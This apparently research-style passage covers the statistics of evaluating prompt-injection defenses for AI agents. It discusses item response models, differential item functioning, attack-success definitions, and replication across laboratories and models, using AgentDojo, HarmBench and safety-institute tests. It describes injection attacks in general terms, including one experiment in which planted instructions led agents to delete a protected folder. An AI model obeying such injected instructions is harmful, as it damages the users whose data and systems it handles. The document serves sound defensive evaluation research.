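Item response models spread out scores that bunch near 100%, but much of the spread at the top depends on very few responses. On the Anthropic Red Team benchmark, 67 of 77 models behaved safely on over 95% of items, and their estimated strengths ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. A score of 99.9% on 1,000 items means one failure, and a second failure would lower the log-odds from 6.9 to 6.2. Scores for two defenses that stop nearly every attack would be just as sensitive to a few responses, and spreading them out wouldn't make the difference between them any more certain.

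### What the AgentDojo data can identify

Fitting these models requires the result of each attack, which most papers on defenses don't report. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that AI evaluators should have to publish results for each item. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Measurement Data Bank* collects such data, including a matrix for AgentDojo, the benchmark by Debenedetti and colleagues. The matrix has 29 subjects and 1,081 items, with 74% of the cells filled.

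Seven of the subjects are agents labeled as having an added defense. Meta-SecAlign-70B appears both with and without an added defense, although its training is itself a defense. GPT-4o has a mean score of 0.445 alone, 0.510 with spotlighting, 0.509 when the user's request is repeated, 0.352 with the tool filter and 0.170 with a detector. Only one of these four defenses also appears on other models.

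| Model | Nothing added | Repeating the request | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.445 | 0.509 | +0.064 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 0.320 | 0.400 | +0.080 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.307 | 0.266 | −0.041 |
| Meta-SecAlign-70B | 0.406 | 0.420 | +0.014 |

The matrix could therefore show whether the effect of repeating the request varies across four models, two of which are closely related. A quarter of the cells are empty, so a fit should use only the items that both versions of a model attempted. The matrix can't show whether any two added defenses keep their order from one model to another. Spotlighting appears only on GPT-4o, so its average strength can't be separated from how well it suits that model.

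The scores are hard to interpret as measures of resistance to attack. The Data Bank describes the benchmark as covering both task utility and attacker-goal success, and some items are ordinary tasks with no attack. Two of the sample attacks demand a long series of emails and deletions, yet no subject's response to either is marked "correct". If "correct" meant resisting, every agent tested on them would have carried out the whole series, which is implausible. The tool filter, which let through no attacks in the banking tests by Sakib and colleagues, scores below GPT-4o with no defense. Anyone fitting a strength for each defense would first have to use the logs to score resistance separately from task completion.

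The Data Bank also lists results from the LLMail-Inject contest, which look more promising. Each of the 23 subjects is a combination of model, defense and contest phase, and the outcome is attack success. However, the 207,291 items are mostly texts that each team chose to send to each defended assistant. If a text went to only one assistant, a success could mean that the text was strong or the assistant was weak. Only texts that teams sent to several assistants help separate these two explanations.

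*AutoDojo*'s comparison with fixed attacks is better suited to this purpose. *AutoDojo* ran the same 389 attacks on five models, testing each model with no defense and with each of ten defenses, which makes 55 test-takers. With the result of each attack on each test-taker, a researcher could estimate δ for every defense and the variance of γ, although five models would give only a rough estimate of that variance.

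### Few test-takers, many of them related

Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) warn in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* that AI benchmark data often departs from the conditions of human testing, which the standard estimation tools were designed for. Benchmarks typically have far more items and fewer test-takers, and the test-takers' abilities may cluster. Bulut reports that Jiang and colleagues got poor estimates of item parameters with 30 test-takers, one more than the AgentDojo matrix has.

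*Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) seems to contradict this. It fitted item difficulties for several reasoning and coding benchmarks with only 12 models, then refitted them with one model left out at a time. The new difficulties had an average correlation of at least 0.97 with the originals, but each refit used 11 of the same 12 models, so the two sets were bound to agree closely. Splitting the models into separate halves, as Fonseca Rivera and colleagues did, is a much harder test. Difficulty is also easier to estimate than discrimination.

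There are fewer independent test-takers than rows, because many models are related. Of the 192 models that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested, 36 are versions of Alibaba's Qwen. Five of the 29 subjects in the AgentDojo matrix are the same version of GPT-4o. Treating such rows as independent makes the estimates look more certain than they are, an error called pseudo-replication. *AI Cartography* (2026) corrects for it with mixed-effects models, which allow results from the same group to resemble each other. For the 55 test-takers in *AutoDojo*, the fit would need a term for each of the five models, and conclusions about new models would still be based on five cases.

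### Attacks that carry no information

An attack that fails against every agent, or succeeds against every agent, provides no information about which agent is stronger. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues removed such items along with unanswered ones, which left 5,067 of the original 5,255. More items would likely be lost in a test of defenses on strong models, because most standard attacks fail against those models even without a defense.

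The same problem affects a defense that stops every attack. Its strength δ has no finite estimate, because raising δ always improves the fit. Priors make the estimate finite but also largely determine it, so ranking two such defenses would still require harder attacks.

Adaptive attacks are harder to fit into this framework. A search like the one in *AutoDojo* produces separate injections for each pairing of defense and model. Without injections shared across pairings, an item response model cannot separate the difficulty of the attacks from the strength of the pairing.

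Researchers could fill in the table by replaying each of these injections on every other pairing. The comparison would still be unfair to the original target, because the search kept each injection for having beaten that pairing. The injection would be harder for the target to resist than for another pairing of equal strength, which is known as differential item functioning, so the target would look weaker than it is. Running an equally long search against every pairing and replaying all the resulting injections on all of them would even out the disadvantage, but would require many more runs.

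## Testing whether attacks measure the same thing on every model

An item response model usually gives each attack one difficulty for all agents, but an attack may be unusually easy or hard for one model family to resist. Suppose a provider trained its models on the exact wording of AgentDojo's standard attack. Those models would resist it more often than their general resistance predicts, and a test built on that wording would overstate their resistance. Psychologists have the same problem when they give one questionnaire in two countries, and some of their methods for detecting it also apply to agents.

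### Measurement invariance and its levels

The main concepts come from Meredith (1993), in *Measurement Invariance, Factor Analysis and Factorial Invariance*. A test is measurement invariant if people with the same level of a trait have the same distribution of scores, whichever group they belong to. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, write the condition as

F(X | ξ, g) = F(X | ξ),

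where F is the distribution of the scores X, ξ (xi) is the trait and g is the group. For agents, X could be the results on a set of attacks, ξ the agent's resistance to prompt injection and g the family of its underlying model. Families may differ in average resistance. Invariance only requires that two equally resistant agents, one built on Claude and one on GPT, have the same chance of resisting each attack.

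Researchers usually test this in stages, using a simple equation for the score on each item:

X = α + λξ + ε.

Here X could be the share of repeated runs in which an agent resists one attack. The loading λ measures how strongly that share depends on resistance ξ, the intercept α is the share when ξ is zero, and ε is noise. In an item response model, the loading corresponds to discrimination and the intercept to difficulty. Each level of invariance adds a requirement to the one before.

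| Level | Must be equal across model families | What researchers can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which attacks depend on which traits | Whether the test covers the same traits |
| Metric | Loadings | How much resistance a defense adds |
| Scalar | Intercepts | The resistance of agents from different families |
| Strict | Amount of noise | Individual scores, with equal precision |

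If a defense adds δ units of resistance, the score rises by λδ regardless of the intercept. Comparing a defense's effect on two model families therefore requires equal loadings but not equal intercepts. If δ is 1 on both families but λ is 0.2 for one and 0.1 for the other, the score rises by 20 percentage points on the first family and 10 on the second. An analyst who assumed equal loadings would mistake this difference for a defense-by-model interaction.

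When intercepts are unequal and each defense ran on a different model, an agent with defense A may have a lower ASR than an agent with defense B only because the attacks are easier for its model to resist.

Ranking two defenses on the same model requires much less. Their scores differ by λ(δ_A − δ_B), and the sign of that difference is the same for any positive λ. If there is only one trait, unequal loadings or intercepts between model families can't reverse the order of defenses. A reversal requires several traits, a true interaction, or attacks that favor one defense for reasons unrelated to general resistance. For example, a filter may recognize the texts on a public list without stopping new ones any better. To detect that, researchers would have to test invariance between agents with defense A and agents with defense B, not just between model families.

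Researchers disagree about how much invariance is enough. Meredith argued that fairness in hiring and admissions tests requires strict invariance, and Wu, Li and Zumbo call it necessary for comparing a trait across groups. *Confirmatory Factor Analysis and Item Response Theory* (Reise, Widaman and Pugh, 1993) compared mood ratings from Minnesota and China and considered partial invariance as a basis for a common scale. If partial invariance is enough, a test can still be useful when a few attacks work differently across models, provided researchers can identify them.

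### Finding an attack that favors one family

Differential item functioning (DIF) means that an item is harder for one group than for another group of equal overall strength. The Mantel-Haenszel method tests for DIF by comparing the groups only within bands of similar strength. In this invented example, 60 agents from each of two model families face the same attack. The agents are sorted into bands by their results on a larger set of attacks.

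| Overall resistance | Family X resisted | Family Y resisted |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 2 of 10 | 15 of 30 |
| Medium | 10 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| High | 24 of 30 | 9 of 10 |
| All | 36 of 60 (60%) | 40 of 60 (67%) |

Y does better than X within every band, but their totals are similar because half of X's agents are in the high band, compared with a sixth of Y's.

To combine the bands, multiply Y's successes by X's failures in each band, divide by the number of agents in the band, and add up the results:

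15 × 8 / 40 + 16 × 10 / 40 + 9 × 6 / 40 = 8.35.

Then do the same with Y's failures and X's successes:

15 × 2 / 40 + 4 × 10 / 40 + 1 × 24 / 40 = 2.35.

The ratio is 3.6, so an agent from family Y has about 3.6 times the odds of resisting this attack as an equally strong agent from family X. Without DIF, the ratio would be about 1. The standard significance test gives a p-value of about 0.02. That would be convincing for a single attack chosen in advance, but among 400 attacks with no DIF, about 20 would have p-values below 0.05 by chance.

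The method can only find attacks that stand out from the rest. If every attack were harder for family X by the same amount, X's agents would drop into lower bands and no single attack would look unusual. Researchers can't distinguish this from lower resistance using the data alone, so they need anchor items that they have reason to believe are equally hard for both groups.

### Who the test-takers are

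The example assumes 60 independent agents per family, which is unrealistic. An exam may have thousands of students, but one model is in a sense a single test-taker. Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) note in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* that some researchers treat a model as an individual and others as a population.

Counting repeated runs of the same model as separate test-takers can't show whether an attack separates resistant agents from vulnerable ones, because the runs all have the same underlying resistance and differ only by chance. Sühr and colleagues gave GPT-4 a 60-item personality test 100 times. For an item about being inventive, open-mindedness explained about 36% of the variance in a human sample but only about 6% in GPT-4's answers, so the loadings were far from equal. GPT-4 also gave the same answer every time on 18 items, which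 the researchers had to exclude.

Another option is to vary the settings, prompts or training checkpoints of each model. This creates more test-takers, but they resemble each other. If there are n agents in groups of m related versions, and ρ is the correlation between versions in the same group, the effective number is roughly

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

If the 60 agents in each family are 15 models with four settings each, and ρ is 0.9, the effective number of agents is 60 / 3.7, or about 16. Applying the same correction to the significance test raises the p-value from 0.02 to about 0.2, so the evidence of DIF mostly disappears.

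Different models from one developer vary more, but they often share training data and methods, and there may be only ten or twenty of them.

Comparing defenses is a better design because the same models can appear in both groups. A researcher could run 20 models with defense A and again with defense B, then look for attacks that are unusually easy for agents with A to resist. Differences between models would affect both groups equally. The study would still have only 20 models, and related models would provide less independent evidence.

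### An audit of a safety benchmark

In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) applied these methods to published results for 81 chat models on 398 items from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests. None of the models had an added defense, so the audit is evidence about how safety items behave across models, not about defense rankings.

First, they tested whether a single trait could explain the results. They fitted several item response models to 80% of the responses and used them to predict the rest. The best version with one trait gave the actual outcomes an average probability of about 72% (a geometric mean, calculated from the published log-loss). A version with three traits, one each for direct requests, requests inside a longer scenario, and requests for copyrighted text, reached about 77% and predicted better in all five random splits of the data.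 Seven traits, one for each type of harm, predicted about as well as three.

Copyright items differed most from the others. Stewart and colleagues suggest that whether a model reproduces protected text depends mostly on what it memorized rather than on its willingness to refuse. But even after they removed the copyright items, two traits predicted slightly better than one, so HarmBench fails the one-trait assumption before any comparison of loadings or intercepts.

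The researchers then compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models using the Mantel-Haenszel method. They simulated 5,000 datasets without DIF to estimate how large differences could be by chance, and flagged only items with larger differences. Thirteen items showed DIF when they matched models on a single overall score, but only one did when they matched models separately on the three types of item.

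This drop fits Meredith's argument that biased items probably depend on some irrelevant trait. If one developer's models are better at refusing copyright requests and worse at refusing direct ones, they will differ on both types from other developers' models with the same total score. Stewart and colleagues warn that the separate scores may also have absorbed real differences between developers, because the scores are calculated from the same items being tested.

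Closed models passed 77.6% of items on average and open-weight models passed 50.7%, but no item showed DIF between the two groups. Items can therefore work similarly in both groups even when average safety differs widely.

Even if the developer alone determined the result on all 13 flagged items, and always in the same direction, the average score would move by only 3.3 points. That is small compared with the gap between closed and open models, but larger than many gaps between defenses. The test could also have missed many smaller differences, because with only 32 models it could detect only large ones on single items.

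### Invariance across languages

Two other studies looked for DIF between languages instead of developers. The same models took the test in every language, which makes matching easier.

In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) used 315 harmful requests that already existed in ten languages. They tested 16 closed models in 61 configurations, which differed mostly in the settings that control randomness, and collected 1.9 million responses. Their statistical model has separate terms for a request's difficulty in English, the overall difficulty of each language, and any extra difficulty of one request in one language (DIF). They used the 40 requests whose results changed least between languages as anchors.

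Including the DIF term improved the model's predictions. Given one safe and one unsafe response, the model rated the safe one more likely to be safe 94% of the time with the term and 89% without it. Some of the largest DIF values came from bad translations, such as "hot-wire a car" becoming "warm a car", but translation quality explained only about 1% of the overall variation in DIF.

Researchers choose the anchors and the reference language by judgment. When Zhang and colleagues replaced English with other reference languages, the lists of the 100 largest DIF values shared only about half their entries. A study of agents would likewise have to choose which model family to treat as the reference.

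Zhang and colleagues also found that one trait dominated their data, which seems to conflict with the HarmBench audit. But their requests did not include HarmBench's copyright or long-scenario items, and they used a looser criterion, accepting one trait if the first factor was at least three times as large as the second. The ratio was 7.4 on these requests and only 3.3 on a second dataset. Both datasets could still contain a smaller second trait.

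*Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) tested about 100 open models on translated math problems and general knowledge questions, which measure ability rather than safety. The order of items by difficulty was moderately consistent across languages, but the items' discrimination was much less consistent. If the same is true of attacks, equal loadings would be the hardest condition to meet, and that condition is needed to compare the size of a defense's effect across models.

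| Study | Groups compared | Test-takers | Items with DIF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stewart and colleagues | OpenAI and Anthropic models | 21 and 11 | 3% |
| Stewart and colleagues | Closed and open models | 81 in total | 0% |
| Dhar and colleagues, math | English and ten other languages | 102 in every language | 48% |
| Dhar and colleagues, knowledge | English and six other languages | 103 in every language | 32% |

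Differential item functioning may not be rarer between developers than between languages, since Dhar and colleagues had more test-takers, the same models in every group and a looser cutoff. Translation also changes the text of an item, while two models usually receive the same text. There is no comparable estimate for prompt injection attacks on agents with added defenses.

### When two attack success rates are comparable

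Invariance concerns a trait behind the scores. Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing attack success rates that are more basic than invariance. The underlying probabilities must be comparable, and the measurement must be accurate.

They call the first condition conceptual coherence. As an example of its failure, they criticize a comparison of two jailbreak methods with attack success rates of 89% and 31%. The first method counted as successful if any of 392 responses was harmful, while the second got only one response. A method with a 1% chance of success per response would succeed at least once in 392 attempts 98% of the time.

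They call the second condition measurement validity. If a judge decides which attacks succeeded, its errors affect the result:

expected ASR = TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p).

Here p is the true success rate, TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognizes, and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. In one example, two systems have a true rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on both, but the measured ASRs are 46% and 60% because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on each system.

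To compare defenses A and B on models X and Y, a researcher needs four attack success rates, one for each pair of defense and model. These rates are comparable only if all four tests use the same attacker goals, number of attempts and definition of success. An adaptive attacker may use different text against each pair, but should have the same resources.

Validity is less demanding when defenses are compared within one model. If the judge has the same error rates for both defenses, the measured gap is the true gap multiplied by (TPR − FPR), so it shrinks but the order stays the same as long as TPR is larger than FPR. A judge whose error rates depend on the defense can change the order. Suppose the true rates are 20% with A and 25% with B on both models, and the judge normally has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5%. But on model Y, defense A makes the agent quote each planted instruction while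 refusing it, which raises the judge's FPR for A to 15%.

| | True ASR, both models | Measured on X | Measured on Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense A | 20% | 22% | 30% |
| Defense B | 25% | 26% | 26% |

The result looks like a rank reversal, even though each defense works the same way on both models. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's accuracy separately for each system and attack method. For defenses, that would mean checking a sample of judgments for every combination of defense and model.

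### One set of trials, three success rates

Checking results with code avoids the errors of a language model judge, but researchers still have to define success. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* shows how much the definition can matter. In one experiment, 29 models with a tool for deleting files faced 50 differently worded attacks. The agent was supposed to preserve one project folder. None of the attacks named a folder, so the model had to choose which one to delete. The paper scored the same 14,294 trials in three ways.

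| What counts as a successful attack | Mean ASR |
|---|---|
| A delete call that names the protected folder | 1.2% |
| A delete call that covers the protected folder, including calls on a parent folder | 12.9% |
| Any delete call | 20.2% |

The author chose the first rule before collecting the data and the second afterward. Choosing a rule after seeing the results is usually a warning sign, but the second rule is closer to the harm at issue. Deleting a parent folder would normally delete the protected one too. (The test only simulated deletions.)

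The choice of rule also changes the order of the models. GPT-4.1-mini ties for safest under the first rule, with an ASR of 0.0%, but is the second most vulnerable under the second, at 41.4%. Gemini-2.5-Flash has the highest ASR under the first rule (8.0%) but ranks seventh under the second. Among the 21 models with at least one success under the second rule, 66 of the 210 pairs swap places between the first two rules, and Kendall's tau with the correction for ties is 0.23. The rankings under the second and third rules are much more similar, with a tau of 0.76.

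The first rule clearly does not measure the same thing on every model. Its result depends on both whether a model obeys the attack and how it writes the folder's name, and models write the name differently. When a different attack named the folder explicitly, all three rules gave identical counts.

These trials compare undefended models, but a defense could cause the same error. Suppose a defense adds a system prompt that mentions the parent folder. Some models might then name the parent folder in their delete calls, and their ASR under the first rule would fall even if they deleted just as often. On models that already named the parent folder, the defense would seem to have no effect.

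### Whether a practical ranking needs a trait

A company choosing between two defenses may only need to know which one lets through fewer harmful actions, not whether "resistance" is a single trait. It can find out by comparing the defenses' ASRs on its own model, provided the attacks resemble those it expects and the definition of success matches the harm it wants to prevent. The comparison must still meet both of Chouldechova and colleagues' conditions, but it doesn't require measurement invariance across model families.

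Sühr and colleagues partly accept this argument. They object to treating benchmark scores as measurements of a trait, but agree that benchmarks are useful for ranking models. In image recognition research, models often kept their order on a recreated test even though their accuracy changed. Sühr and colleagues add that the order is stable only when the models were trained on the same data. In some other studies, results on two versions of a test were unrelated or moved in opposite directions.

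That limit matters to anyone applying a published ranking to a new model. The underlying models come from different companies and learned from different data, so stable rankings in image recognition are weak evidence about whether defenses will keep their order. Testing the defenses on several models gives more direct evidence and doesn't require assuming a latent trait. Tests of invariance are most useful after an order has changed, because they can help show whether a few unusual attacks or a broader interaction caused the change.

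A ranking can also stay much the same despite a lot of DIF. Dhar and colleagues selected the most informative half of the items in one language and compared the models' order on that half with their order on the full test in another language. With the simplest item response model, the typical correlation was 0.95 for math and 0.88 for general knowledge, even though a third to a half of the items showed DIF. Shifts in different directions partly cancel out, and they are less likely to change the order when test-takers differ widely in ability. The leading defenses are often much closer together, as in *ActGuard*'s results on AgentDyn, so even a few attacks that favor one defense could change the ranking.

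## Replication across laboratories and models

In almost every comparison of defenses so far, a single team chose the models, wrote the prompts and scored the results. When two teams get different rankings, the cause could be their models or how they built their tests. Psychologists have the same problem with experiments on people and have run large joint projects to measure how much results differ between laboratories.

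### One protocol at many sites

The first Many Labs project repeated a set of well-known psychology experiments on 36 groups of participants, 6,344 people in all. Every site used identical materials, which participants saw in a web browser. The researchers estimated each effect at each site, then pooled the estimates to get an average effect and a measure of how much the effect truly varied. McShane, Tackett and colleagues (2018), in *Large Scale Replication Projects in Contemporary Psychological Research*, count 14 successful replications out of 16. (The project's own paper, *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, groups the effects into 13.)

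Another project, the Open Science Collaboration, repeated 100 psychology findings once each. Only 36% of the repeats were statistically significant, compared with 97% of the original studies. With one repeat per finding, nobody can tell whether an effect that failed to appear never existed or depends on who takes part. Testing a published defense on one new model has the same weakness. If the defense fails there, the original result may have been a fluke, or the defense may work on only some models.

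### Measuring real differences between sites

Estimates vary between sites partly because each site tests a limited number of people. Two statistics separate this sampling error from real differences, which statisticians call heterogeneity. The first, τ, is the standard deviation of the true effects across sites. (It has nothing to do with Kendall's tau.) The second, I², is the share of the variance in the observed effects that comes from true differences:

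I² = τ² / (τ² + σ²),

where σ is the typical standard error of one site's estimate.

I² is easy to misread because it depends on the size of each test, as *From Five‐Number Summary to Absolute Heterogeneity* points out. Suppose a defense lowers the log-odds of attack success by 1.0 on average, from an ASR of 30% to about 14%, and τ across models is 0.6. With 50 attacks per condition, I² is about 58%. With 500, it is about 93%, although the models differ just as much. τ is more useful for a company that wants to know how much a defense's effect varies.

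In the first Many Labs project, estimated heterogeneity was above zero for all 14 effects that replicated, with an average I² of 40%. McShane and colleagues find this striking because the project had tried to remove every difference in procedure. They treat this heterogeneity as a lower bound for ordinary studies, which also differ in their materials and methods. Meta-analyses of such studies in a leading psychology journal had a median I² of over 70%.

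Later projects suggest that 40% is somewhat high for identical protocols. *Heterogeneity in effect size estimates* (Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues, 2024) reanalyzed 70 effects from 13 multi-laboratory papers. The median heterogeneity corresponds to an I² of about 14%, and the estimate was zero for 19 effects. Heterogeneity was much larger when researchers changed the experimental design instead of the participants (a median I² of about 91%) or had different analysts work on the same data (about 94%). Those last two figures are rough because they come from only two and three papers, respectively.

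If agent tests follow the same pattern as the psychology results, differences between teams' setups could matter more than differences between models. But language models may differ from each other more than groups of human participants do, so the psychology results aren't enough to establish this.

Heterogeneity estimates from a few sites are also biased. McShane and colleagues warn that when true effects vary, the usual methods underestimate heterogeneity and too often put it at zero. Von Hippel (2015), in *The heterogeneity statistic I2 can be biased in small meta-analyses*, calculated that with seven studies and a true value of 80%, I² averages 52%. When there is little heterogeneity, I² tends to be too high, averaging 12% for seven studies with none.

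This weakens one of McShane and colleagues' examples. They split 1,000 online participants from Many Labs into seven groups by day and report an average I² of 21%, but chance alone would produce much of that. The 40% is more reliable because it comes from 36 sites. Comparisons of defenses rarely use as many as seven models, so a low I² in such a study would be weak evidence that a defense works equally well on every model.

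### Predicting the effect on the next model

Pooled results usually come with a confidence interval for the average effect. A company about to change models needs a prediction interval instead, which is a range for the effect on one new model. Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter (2009), in *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis*, propose

mean ± t × √(τ² + SE²).

SE is the standard error of the mean effect. The multiplier t comes from the t-distribution with k − 2 degrees of freedom, where k is the number of sites (here, models). It is larger when there are few models, because τ is then uncertain too. The formula needs at least three models.

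One meta-analysis combined 14 studies that compared how well people with and without eating disorders switch between tasks. The interval for the average difference was 0.19 to 0.53, clearly above zero. The prediction interval for a new study was −0.01 to 0.74, so the next study might find no difference.

The table applies the formula to the defense above, with a mean effect of −1.0 and τ = 0.6. Each model's effect has a standard error of 0.3, which requires about 150 attacks per condition. The standard error of the mean effect is 0.3 with five models and 0.15 with twenty.

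| Models tested | Interval for the mean effect | Prediction interval for the next model | Chance the defense raises ASR there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −1.95 to −0.05 | −3.1 to +1.1 | 12% |
| 10 | −1.49 to −0.51 | −2.5 to +0.5 | 8% |
| 20 | −1.32 to −0.68 | −2.3 to +0.3 | 6% |
| Unlimited | −1.00 | −2.2 to +0.2 | 5% |

With five models, the defense clearly works on average, but it could still raise the ASR on the next model. If that model has an undefended ASR of 30%, the interval for its defended ASR runs from about 2% to 57%. With twenty models, it runs from about 4% to 37%. Testing more models can't shrink the interval to zero, because some of its width comes from real differences between models.

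The same formula works for rankings if the effect is replaced by the difference between two defenses on each model. In the comparison of prompts against task tampering, the tailored trust prompt lowered the ASR on all five models. A rough calculation from those results, which treats the runs as independent, gives a mean effect of −0.86, a τ of 0.39 and a prediction interval from −2.2 to +0.5. Because the interval includes zero, the prompt could still fail to lower the ASR on a sixth model.

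Sandwiching also beat spotlighting on all five models, by 0.48 on average. The prediction interval for that difference runs from −1.03 to +0.07, and spotlighting has about a 3% chance of winning on the next model. The interval is less than half as wide as the one for the tailored prompt's effect. At least for these prompts, it is easier to predict which of two defenses will do better on a new model than how well either will work.

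Five models are too few to test the assumptions behind these intervals. *When should meta‐analysis avoid making hidden normality assumptions?* notes that the formula relies on normally distributed effects. Higgins and colleagues also require that nobody could have predicted which sites would have the larger effects. A new model trained on the attacks in the test would break that condition. *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis* defines the 95% as an average over many possible studies, so the share of models that a particular interval covers may be far from 95%.

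### Models as sites, or models crossed with laboratories

There are two ways to adapt the Many Labs design to defenses. In the simpler one, a single laboratory tests the same defenses on many models, treating each model as a site. Several of the comparisons above have this form. It shows how much the ranking varies between models when one laboratory runs all the tests. It can't show whether another laboratory would get the same ranking on the same models, because the first laboratory's choices affect every result.

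In the other design, several laboratories each test every defense on every model. The lead of defense A over defense B then has four parts:

lead in laboratory l on model m = average lead + model part + laboratory part + remainder.

The remainder covers chance and anything peculiar to one laboratory's work on one model. Repeated runs would separate the two. The numbers in this invented example are A's lead in percentage points.

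| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory 1 | +8 | +6 |
| Laboratory 2 | −3 | −5 |

If laboratory 1 published only its result for model X and laboratory 2 only its result for model Y, defense A would lead by 8 points in one paper and trail by 5 in the other. Readers would probably conclude that the ranking depends on the model. The full table shows that the model accounts for 2 points of this 13-point difference and the laboratory for 11. Perhaps laboratory 2 worded defense A badly or set a filter's threshold too high.

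Psychologists can't fully separate these two parts, because they can't send the same participants to 36 laboratories. Researchers who study agents can run the same model anywhere, so a crossed design is far more practical for them.

### Three tests by government institutes

The closest real cases come from AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test AI models. In a pilot by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), American, British and Singaporean teams tested one model, Llama-3.1 405B, on the same benchmarks. One was SQuAD2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer. It is scored by F1, which combines the share of the model's answers that were right with the share of the right answers it found.

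| Institute | Prompt | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| UK | Basic instructions, no examples | 73.3 |
| Singapore | Basic instructions, four examples | 77.5 |
| US | Detailed instructions and step-by-step reasoning, no examples | 82.7 |

The standard deviation of the three scores is 4.7 points, more than ten times the margins of error that the UK and US reported. The institutes varied the prompts on purpose, so the spread shows how much a team's choices can affect scores rather than how much they usually do.

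On a math benchmark, accidental differences in the teams' software led to different scores. Singapore scored 89.9%, the UK 94.8%, and the US 96.4%. The teams shared their code and logs and traced the gap to how the software extracted the final answer and how long a response it allowed. Without the logs, readers could have attributed the gap to the model. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%.

*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on the network's third joint exercise, which focused on agents and involved nine members. One of its two parts tested two models on 156 tasks in each of nine languages. The tasks involved fraud or leaks of sensitive information, and some contained prompt injections. Singapore ran the main tests, while other members translated the tasks and graded the agents' behavior, so the exercise is better evidence about languages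 and graders than about independently built tests. The two language models used as judges disagreed with the human graders in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the judge and the language.

The grading also did not separate safety from ability, a problem ASR has too when a defense makes an agent inactive. Both agents resisted injections better in Farsi than in English when the user's task was harmless. The Canadian team suspects that the agents were worse at following injected instructions in Farsi, since their tool calls failed more often.

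The other part tested two open models on hacking challenges. UK, EU and Australian teams agreed on a baseline, with ten attempts per task, then each varied different settings. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, lowered one model's success rate and left the other's unchanged. The report's summary swaps the two models. The model whose rate didn't change ran with additional limits on randomness, so the two models did not really receive the same treatment, which may explain the difference.

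Errors in the test environment also affected the models unequally. A keyword search found signs of such errors in 40% of one model's failures and 13% of the other's. In one task, four out of ten attempts failed because the instructions gave the wrong file name.

The test closest to a crossed design is a joint study by Singapore and South Korea. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues) describes 12 office, customer service and personal tasks that required an agent to handle sensitive data, with no attacker involved. The two countries' institutes agreed on the tasks and grading criteria, but each built its own software. Both ran the same three unnamed models ten times per task. The table shows the share of runs that met every criterion for correctness and for safety on the six tasks Singapore designed.

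| Model | Correct, Singapore's software | Correct, Korea's software | Safe, Singapore's software | Safe, Korea's software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 38.3% | 41.7% | 51.7% | 56.7% |
| B | 58.3% | 35.0% | 100% | 98.3% |
| C | 50.0% | 43.3% | 55.0% | 47.5% |

Model B ranks first for correctness with the Singapore laboratory's software and last with the Korean laboratory's. Its score drops by 23 points, about 2.6 standard errors if all runs are independent. The uncertainty is larger than that, because the 60 runs cover only six tasks and this is the most striking of several comparisons. Model B is the safest with both laboratories' software, by more than 40 points. Models A and C swap places on safety, but their scores are close with either software.

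On the six Korean tasks, part of the disagreement came from a rule about unfinished runs. Model C completed the task correctly in 65.4% of Singapore's runs and 50.0% of Korea's. But Singapore left out eight of its 60 runs because they hit the step limit, while Korea left out none. Counting those eight as failures lowers Singapore's figure to 56.7%, which removes more than half the gap.

### Evidence from separate teams

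None of these three exercises ranked defenses. As of December 2026, no multi-laboratory replication of agent defenses appears to have been published, only separate studies that happen to overlap.

Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff (2024), in *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?*, retested five prompting techniques from earlier papers on six models. The techniques concern reasoning rather than safety, but like prompt defenses, they add text to a model's input. Most had no significant effect. Prompting a model to think step by step had raised accuracy by about 36% on average in the original study but made no difference on average in the retest. The newer models may reason that way without the prompt.

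Another technique, Re-Reading, states the task twice, much as sandwiching does. In a retest, it helped two Llama 3 models but none of the other four, including GPT-3.5, on which the original paper had reported a gain. Because the retest also used different questions, it is unclear whether the questions or the team's setup caused the disagreement. A crossed design with shared questions would have separated the two possible causes.

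Sandwiching and spotlighting are probably the pair of agent defenses that the most teams have measured. The table collects results from earlier sections, all from tests that used fixed attacks and put malicious text in material the agent reads.

| Comparison | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Task tampering | 5 | Sandwiching has the lower ASR on all five |
| *ActGuard* on AgentDyn | 1 | Sandwiching is lower |
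| Nasr and colleagues on AgentDojo | 4 | Sandwiching is lower on two, one tie, spotlighting is lower on one |
| Sakib and colleagues on banking tasks | 3, combined | Sandwiching is lower |

Sandwiching has a lower ASR than spotlighting on eight of the ten models with separate results, even though the teams used different wording, attacks and models. McShane and colleagues argue that agreement under such varied conditions is stronger evidence of a stable effect than agreement under a rigid protocol. By that standard, this is fairly good evidence that sandwiching beats spotlighting against fixed attacks. The evidence doesn't extend to adaptive attacks, under which spotlighting did much better than sandwiching on GPT-5 Mini.

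Few other pairs have been measured this often, and the teams overlapped only by chance. If their results had differed, readers couldn't have learned why from the papers.

### A replication design for defenses

A proper replication would need at least ten models from several developers. In the worked example, going from five models to ten narrows the prediction interval by about a third, and going from ten to twenty narrows it by about another tenth.

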